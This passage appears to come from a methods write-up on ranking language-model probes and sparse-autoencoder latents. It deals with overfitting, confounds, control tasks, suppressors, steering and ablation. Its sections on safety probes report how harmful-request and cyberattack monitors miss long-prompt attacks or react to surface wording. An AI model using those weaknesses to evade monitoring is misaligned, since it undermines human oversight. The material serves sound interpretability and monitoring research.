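The ceiling applies only to linear probes on the same activations. For probes on several layers, the limit is the T² of all those layers' activations combined. SAE latents can exceed the ceiling because ReLU makes them nonlinear. If a concept is present at both ends of a line in the activation space and absent in the middle, a linear probe along that line may show no difference between the class means. Two latents, one covering each end, would both detect the concept. A high shrinkage intensity can also push the estimated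 total above the ceiling by overcounting copies, as described earlier.

### Scoring probes on their training data

A t-score calculated on a probe's training data can be meaningless. With 100 statements and several thousand numbers in each activation, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always output exactly 1 for every statement in one class and 0 for every statement in the other, even if the labels are random. The standard deviation within each class is then zero, which makes the t-score infinite and the within-class correlations undefined.

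More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a researcher compresses the activations to 100 dimensions and fits LDA to 1,000 statements with random labels. By the earlier formula, the average T² expected by chance is 111, so the useless probe would have a t-score of about 10.5 on its training data. Since the inflation grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, a ranking on training data would favour the probes that overfit most.

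Testing on held-out data identifies such probes. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes to classify the evidence given to a language model into three types. Their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models with real labels, but averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance, when the training labels were shuffled.

Choosing the best of many probes on the test set brings back some of the inflation. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on each attention head to grade school essays. An attention head is one of the parallel components that move information between tokens, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of them. The researchers reported results for the head that did best on the test set, and acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with earlier grading systems. If 1,024 probes were equally good and had independent errors, the best result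 would typically be about 3.2 standard errors too high.

Validation data can help in choosing between probes, although the chosen probe may not be the best one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choosing among 100 seeds by validation loss reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, compared with the median seed. The best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one. Changing the type of probe reduced test loss more, from 0.064 to 0.025.

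### Wrong labels and confounds

Held-out data can't expose an error that is also in the held-out labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues looked at sentences labelled grammatical that a probe and an SAE latent confidently classified as ungrammatical. The top examples were ungrammatical, so the labels were wrong. These errors lower the t-scores of features that detect grammar correctly, and a probe that reproduces the errors would score higher.

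Even random labelling errors make good probes look more redundant than they are. A mislabelled statement is far from the mean of its assigned class in every good probe's output, which creates a correlation between them. If a fraction e of the labels in each of two equal classes is wrong, and the true class means are d standard deviations apart, two probes with independent errors will have an apparent within-class correlation of

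e(1 − e)d² / (1 + e(1 − e)d²)

With 5% of the labels wrong, this is 0.05 when d is 1 but 0.43 when d is 4. Researchers can check for wrong labels by rereading the statements where all the probes disagree with the label.

A confound is a property that happens to correlate with the concept in the dataset. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead detect which word is present, since most words usually belong to one category. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work in which truth probes failed on negated statements, perhaps because they had learned something else that correlated with truth in their training data.

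Confounds can be hard to notice if the probe also detects part of the real concept. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests using prompts whose harmless examples deliberately contain alarming words. On these prompts, the probes had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a classifier that saw only the text. On a second set of prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

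Adjusting for correlation can make confounds rank higher. In the earlier example, the independent probe C ranked above five near-copies of a strong truth probe, but its score doesn't show that C detects truth. If the true statements in the dataset were longer than the false ones, C could be a probe for sentence length. Its errors would be unrelated to those of the truth probes, so it would rank high by CAT score, as a probe that added new evidence about truth would. Forward selection and lists with one entry per cluster have the same weakness, because they also favour features that differ from those already chosen.

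### Control tasks

One way to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the concept is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigns each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

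| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the first layer, but it could learn almost any labels. The first layer gave higher accuracy but lower selectivity than the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its accuracy may be higher because its activations make individual words easier to identify.

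Control tasks have also revealed more recent mistakes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained small neural networks to recover a model's answers from its activations. On a task about the colours of objects, some networks ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 82% of the time. A control task showed that six of these apparent successes came from exploiting how often each colour was the answer.

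But a good probe can also have low selectivity. The control labels depend on word identity, which the activations usually contain, so control accuracy reflects the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this criticism after its own method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method despite other evidence. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties of sentence structure. These properties depend more on context than on individual words, so the control labels were easier to learn than the real ones.

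A researcher who suspects a particular confound can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the effect of position but removes everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. To check whether truth probes rely on sentence length, a researcher could similarly shuffle the labels among statements of similar length.

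### When the data changes

Because t = t* × r, a probe's t-score might fall on new data for two reasons. The activations may contain less evidence about the concept, which lowers t*, or the best probe for the new data may have different weights, which lowers r. A fall in t* scales every probe's t-score by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but a change in r can reorder them.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) points to the second explanation. It studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one type of task did poorly on others, especially those with long answers, but new probes trained on each task worked well. The activations still contained evidence of correctness, but the old probes were no longer close to the best probe for each new task.

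The Gemini study shows how much the order can change. It tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests in long prompts that also contained large amounts of code. The table shows the error rates for four probes. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless conversations about security |
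|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

A ranking based on short prompts would not show how the four probes differ on long ones. The probes look fairly similar on short attacks, but two of them miss nearly all long attacks. The second linear probe catches most long attacks but raises many false alarms, even though it differs from the first only in how it combines tokens after training.

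Changes in the data don't always cause such failures. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested how well probes predict when a model will assign an obligation to the wrong person or thing. The probes predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did, and they kept this advantage in all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. But each test changed only one of these, and deployment may change several at once.

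Representing the activations differently may make probes more robust. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by how it relates to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. When probes trained on one set of mathematics problems were tested on another, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.630 and an anchored probe had 0.753. But the two performed about equally in another group of tests, so the ranking still needs to be checked on new data when anchors are used.

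### A ranking procedure

The following procedure combines these precautions with the earlier findings about copies and shrinkage.

1. **Split the data three ways.** Use one part to train the probes, one to score them and one to confirm the result. Keep related examples together, so that statements about the same city or passages from the same document don't end up in different parts. If possible, take the confirmation data from a different source.
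2. **Calculate t-scores and within-class correlations on the scoring data.** Keep the probes' weights fixed, standardise their outputs and subtract each class mean before correlating them. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses a similar correction when it measures redundancy between units of a network.
3. **Merge near-copies.** Put any two probes with a correlation of at least 0.85 in the same cluster, and keep the one with the highest t-score. Then compare the T² of these representatives with the T² of all the probes. If merging has lost a lot of evidence, raise the threshold.
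4. **Calculate CAT scores for the representatives only.** Check λ at this stage. A λ of 0.1 can inflate the total for a set of exact copies by at most 11%, but a much higher value means that the scores are moving back toward ordinary t-scores.
5. **Bootstrap the ranks.** Draw new samples of the same size from the scoring data, with replacement, and repeat the scoring on each. Draw whole documents if the examples are tokens. Report how often each cluster comes first or reaches the top of the list.
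6. **Add exact copies.** Duplicate one probe several times and repeat steps 2 to 4. The order of the clusters should stay the same.
7. **Confirm the list.** Score the chosen probes again on the confirmation data, and test them against control labels and any suspected confounds.

Probes for one concept on one layer may all end up in a single cluster at step 3. This result is useful because it means the researcher has found one signal many times. The other members of the cluster are still worth keeping, since they may behave differently on new data.

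The copy test at step 6 can catch mistakes that are hard to see in the scores. Suppose probe A has t = 6, probe B has t = 6.1, and their correlation is 0.5. Their CAT scores are 4.87 and 5.01, so B ranks first. If the researcher adds an exact copy of A and calculates grouped CAT scores for all three probes, A's group gets 5.09 and B gets 4.78. A's group now ranks first, although the copy adds no information. Choosing one representative per cluster before calculating the scores avoids this.

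Using the average of each cluster as its representative could fail the test. If a cluster contains two slightly different probes, adding a copy of one moves the average toward it. Keeping the probe with the highest t-score avoids this problem, although a different probe in the cluster may score highest in another sample.

Bootstrapping would show that the order of A and B is uncertain in any case. The gap between their CAT scores is 0.14, a tenth of its standard error of about 1.41. If the t-scores came from 100 statements, the researcher would need about 40,000 for the gap to reach two standard errors. The Gemini study found similar near-ties among its best probes. It used bootstrapping to estimate how often one type of probe would beat another after the same selection among seeds, and its selected probe beat one close competitor 51% of the time and another 48%. Reporting these as ties is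 more accurate than ranking them.

Resampling the scoring data doesn't account for variation in training. To rank training methods rather than particular probes, a researcher should also retrain the probes on new samples.

### Has anyone used CAT scores on language models?

No published study appears to rank a language model's probes or SAE latents by CAT score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) comes closest, ranking SAE latents from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 with Du and colleagues' extension of Genizi's measure.

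Guo and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding numbers. They scored latents by how well the latents predicted the probability that the model gave to the right answer. That probability is a numerical label, so their ranking is closer to one based on CAR scores than to one based on CAT scores. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, which avoids circular scoring. However, they designed the evaluation to test whether changing a latent changes the model's output, so it doesn't show whether decorrelation kept near-copies out of the top of the list.

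The 113 tasks in SAE-Probes would allow a more direct test. Someone could rank the latents by CAT score instead of mean difference, with and without merging near-copies, and fit the same classifier to the same number of latents. Unlike in the cancer studies, only the ranking would change, so any difference in held-out accuracy would come from the ranking.

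## Does a high rank show that the model uses the feature?

A high rank doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because the CAT score depends only on the features' values and the concept labels. The score would be the same if the rest of the network ignored the feature. A high score doesn't even guarantee that the feature carries information about the concept, because suppressors can also score highly. To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature, along with any copies of it, and see whether the output changes.

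### Three separate claims

A researcher who finds a latent near the top of a ranking for truth might want to make any of these claims:

- The latent carries information about truth, so its average value differs between true and false statements. The t-score tests this.
- A classifier benefits from the latent, so T² falls if the researcher removes it and refits the classifier. The fully adjusted score measures how far.
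- The model's output depends on the latent, so changing it changes the model's answers. None of the scores tests this.

A latent can carry class information, help a classifier, or be used by the model without doing the other two. An exact copy of a good latent carries class information, but it doesn't help a classifier that already has the original. A suppressor helps a classifier even though it has no class information of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the later layers of a network may never use a property that a probe reads accurately.

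### How suppressors earn credit

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain suppressors with an example from brain recordings. One channel records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate should use both channels, but a surgeon who read the weights as a map of the brain signal might cut in the wrong place.

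A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the feature whose class means differ. In another example from the same paper, the class means are 3 apart in the first channel and equal in the second, which is the suppressor. The variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance is −0.30. LDA gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Some of this difference is due to the channels' units, and after standardising, the second channel's weight is 0.77 times the first's. The second channel's CAT score accounts for 18% of the total squared score.

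Haufe and colleagues solve this by converting the weights into an "activation pattern", the covariance between each channel and the classifier's output. For LDA this is proportional to ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ, the difference between the class means, so the suppressor's entry is zero. Dividing each entry by its standard error gives the ordinary t-score.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a more general model with two features:

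x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here z is the class, coded as 1 or −1, and the noise terms η are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier weights x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to −cs₁/s₂, so the suppressor x₂ has a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated.

The suppressor's CAT score follows from the formula for two features. Its t-score is 0, and the within-class correlation is c. If x₁ has a t-score of t₁, then

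CAT for x₂ = ½ t₁ (1/√(1 + c) − 1/√(1 − c))

T² = t₁² / (1 − c²)

Squaring the CAT score and dividing by T² gives the suppressor's share:

½ (1 − √(1 − c²))

With c = 0.8, √(1 − c²) is 0.6 and the suppressor's share of T² is 20%. If x₁ has a t-score of 6, T² is 100 and the CAT scores are 8.94 for x₁ and −4.47 for the suppressor. Ranked by absolute CAT score, the suppressor would therefore place above an independent probe with a t-score of 4.

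This share has the same formula as the share of a probe that adds nothing to the best probe. The next table compares the two cases at a correlation of 0.8.

| Features | t-scores | CAT scores | T² | T² without the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe and a redundant one | 10 and 8 | 8.94 and 4.47 | 100 | 100 |
| Informative feature and a suppressor | 6 and 0 | 8.94 and −4.47 | 100 | 36 |

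Ranking by absolute CAT score does not distinguish the redundant probe from the suppressor. The redundant probe carries plenty of information but adds nothing to the classifier, whereas the suppressor improves the classifier a great deal despite carrying no information by itself. The sign of the score doesn't help, because reversing the suppressor's output would make its score positive. The simplest safeguard is to report each feature's t-score beside its CAT score, since a high absolute CAT score with a t-score near zero suggests a suppressor.

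Among other ways of dividing T², Genizi's measure and Shapley values both give this suppressor 32%, while the Hoffman–Pratt measure gives it nothing because the suppressor's t-score is zero. Wilming and colleagues find that integrated gradients and several other popular attribution methods credit the suppressor. The methods that give it zero include activation patterns and a version of Shapley values that amounts to the Hoffman–Pratt measure. Wilming and colleagues attribute this result to the use of statistics from the data, including correlations. But the CAT score also uses correlations and still credits the suppressor, so using them isn't enough to give it zero.

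Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, calling a suppressor important is always a mistake, even when the suppressor makes a classifier more accurate.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world. But changing a suppressor inside a language model could still change the output. If the network itself subtracts x₂ from x₁ to get a cleaner signal, changing x₂ will change its answers, even though x₂ carries no information about truth. A t-score of zero therefore doesn't rule out the third claim.

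It is unclear how common suppressors are among real probes and latents. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data and known answers.

### Does whitening remove the problem?

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether whitening the data makes attribution methods more accurate. They used images of 8 × 8 pixels, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks of four pixels over a noisy background. Classifiers had to distinguish two classes of image based on these shapes, so a correct explanation would highlight only the shapes' pixels. One task was linear and three were non-linear, including one in which the shapes could appear anywhere and at different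 angles.

The background pixels in the baseline images were independent. Clark and colleagues then smoothed the background so that neighbouring pixels were correlated, which turned some background pixels into suppressors. They whitened these images in five ways, trained classifiers on each version, and applied 16 attribution methods. Their main measure was precision, the proportion of a method's top-ranked pixels that belonged to the shapes.

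Smoothing the background lowered precision. On average, whitening by the correlation matrix, the transformation behind the CAT score, brought precision nearly back to the baseline. ZCA and another closely related method did about as well. Cholesky whitening helped less, as did partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixels don't predict. The benefit varied considerably between attribution methods and types of classifier.

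This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the CAT score. Clark and colleagues evaluated explanations of classifiers trained on whitened images. They did not evaluate CAT scores, and they calculated correlations over all the images instead of within each class. The test may also favour whitening, because smoothing is a linear operation that whitening can largely reverse.

Their theoretical result is less favourable. They applied each whitening method to Wilming and colleagues' two features and calculated the best classifier's new weights. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. It succeeds because the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict is

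x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂

which is already the best combination of the two features. Clark and colleagues note that this result won't hold with more features.

Whitening by the correlation matrix reduces the suppressor's weight without removing it. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 1, the paper's formula gives the suppressor 9% of the total squared weight, and the CAT score gives it 20%. The CAT score uses the within-class correlation of 0.8, while the paper's formula uses the correlation over the whole dataset. That correlation is only 0.57 because the gap between the classes adds to the variance of x₁. Reducing a suppressor's weight may be enough to move it out of the top-ranked pixels, which could explain why precision improved so much in the images.

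Clark and colleagues also warn that if there are more underlying signals than features, whitening has to mix useful signals with noise, which could make explanations worse. Ten truth probes could easily respond to more than ten properties of a text, such as its topic and length, so this limit probably applies to them.

### What happens when researchers steer the top latents?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested both how well latents detect concepts and what they do when changed. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, with labels for four concepts:

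- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The researchers controlled the correlation between two of the labels, usually positive sentiment and science, and trained several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The first test measured how strongly each concept correlated with its best single feature. Logistic regression probes did much better than SAE latents until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. The probes' performance stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined. So a probe is normally the better choice for anyone who already knows which concept they want.

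Most latents responded to only one concept, but it usually took about ten latents to detect a concept as well as possible. The exception was basic ReLU SAEs, whose results were still improving at 10 to 50 latents. The ten latents can't all have been near-copies of each other, since adding near-copies would have improved detection very little.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best way to choose latents depended on how many they kept. On Pythia-70M, ranking by logistic regression weights with an L1 penalty worked better for short lists, but ranking by mean difference overtook it somewhere between five and ten latents. Redundancy could explain why the L1 ranking did better on short lists, since copies of one latent can take up several places in a short list sorted by mean difference. This is only a guess, because they didn't report the correlations between the chosen latents.

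They then tested the latents by steering, which means changing their values while the model runs. For each concept, they set the most strongly correlated latent to five times its maximum value in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed.

Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but it also altered many others. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the summed sizes of the effects on other concepts. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of SAE, two models and two levels of correlation. Even at 0.84, the side effects add up to more than the intended effect. The side effects of a latent for positive sentiment are summed over eight other concepts (two voices, two tenses and four domains), so a selectivity of 0.25 would mean that the average side effect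 was half the size of the intended one.

These side effects didn't come from interactions between latents. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² ≥ 0.98). Two latents can therefore act independently and still both change the same concept. Decorrelating features before ranking them wouldn't prevent this, because it changes only the scores, not the network.

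Choosing latents by gradient times activation produced much larger effects than choosing them by correlation, but slightly lower selectivity. These results are tentative. Five times the maximum is far outside a latent's normal range, so gentler steering might have had fewer side effects, and the sentences were much simpler than ordinary text.

### Rankings for detection and rankings for intervention

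In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared detection with intervention in ten language models and 15 tasks. They calculated differences of means between contrasting words, such as "she" and "he", for both activations and gradients. An activation gradient shows how the model's loss on a given word would change with each number in the activation, and a parameter gradient shows how the loss would change with each of the model's weights.

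The table gives their results for two tasks on Qwen-3.5-2B. The first concerns the gender of a pronoun, and in the second the model has to name the person who receives something. Detection is the lowest of several accuracy measures, out of 100. The effect of intervening is the average change in the probability of the target word, in percentage points, with a limit on how much the intervention may harm the model's general performance.

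| Method | Gender: detection | Gender: effect | Recipient: detection | Recipient: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Difference of means, activations | 100 | 2.0 | 100 | 19.8 |
| Best SAE latent | 97.9 | 20.1 | 99.9 | 4.2 |
| Difference of means, activation gradients | 88.7 | 23.4 | 99.0 | 40.0 |
| Difference of means, parameter gradients | 100 | 12.8 | 99.5 | 49.0 |

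The logistic regression probe detected both concepts perfectly, but moving the activations along its weights changed the probabilities by less than one percentage point. This may be partly because a classifier's weights tilt away from sources of noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a task about countries on Mistral-7B, the probe had a larger effect than the difference of means (43.0 compared with 20.1 percentage points).

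Across all the models and tasks Drechsel and Herbold tested, differences of means were best for detection when calculated from activations and best for intervention when calculated from parameter gradients. Activation gradients had about twice the effect of activations, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used all the layers together instead of selecting one.

Timing seems to explain only part of the gradient methods' advantage. Methods based on activations can only use the word "she" or "he" after it appears, but an intervention has to act before the model produces it. When Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE latents from the activation just before the word, the average effect rose only from 5.0 to 7.5 percentage points, still far below that of the gradient methods.

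CAT scores, like t-scores, use activations, so they are better suited to choosing features for detection than for steering. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE latents in two ways, by how closely they align with a probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of random latents or latents that ranked high only on the first list. A researcher could replace the first list with a CAT score ranking and prioritize latents that rank high on both.

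### Removing one copy is not enough

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a feature by removing it. For an SAE latent, this means subtracting the latent's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activation. For a probe, it means removing the activation's component along the probe's weight vector. A large change in the output suggests that the model uses the feature, but a small change may only mean that a copy of the feature compensates for the loss.

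If five latents are exact copies, the effect of removing some of them depends on how later layers use them, as the next table shows.

| How the model uses the copies | Signal lost without one copy | Signal lost without four | Signal lost without all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| It averages all five | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Any one of them is enough | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| It reads only one of them | 100% for that copy, 0% for the others | 0% if that copy remains, otherwise 100% | 100% |

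The five copies have the same CAT score in every row, but removing them one at a time would give three different impressions of their importance. Only removing all five together gives the same result each time.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this problem in a real network. Removing a single unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the model's next-word predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes the small change to redundancy, since training spreads each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature's direction from the activations instead, which affects all the units that carry the feature.

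Removing one direction may not be enough either. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. The information was still in the activations, so a small effect on the model's performance didn't show that the model didn't use it. A large effect was also inconclusive, because the ablation hadn't removed its target and might have damaged something else.

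Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction, and compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Some representations that had seemed unimportant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task. In every pretrained model tested, the layer where a variable was easiest to read differed from the layer where removing it did the most damage. A ranking of probes by layer could therefore put the most readable layer first even if the model depends more on another. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so nonlinear copies of the variable may remain.

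Networks can also compensate after an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers removed the main attention heads that copy a name to the output, and a backup head took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by removing the main components first, then checking which of the others have become important. Researchers can test features the same way, by removing the top cluster and remeasuring the effects of the others.

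To check a CAT ranking, a researcher could ablate each cluster as a whole, including the copies left off the final list. For probes, the researcher would train a new probe after each ablation and repeat until a new probe can no longer detect the concept. If the ranking reflects what the model uses, removing high-ranked clusters should hurt performance on the task more than removing low-ranked clusters or random sets of features of the same size. The test should also measure how much each removal hurts performance on unrelated text.

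Steering tests whether the model can respond to a feature, while ablation tests whether the model depends on it for ordinary inputs. Running both tests on the top clusters by CAT score and by t-score would show whether adjusting for correlation helps pick better features to intervene on.
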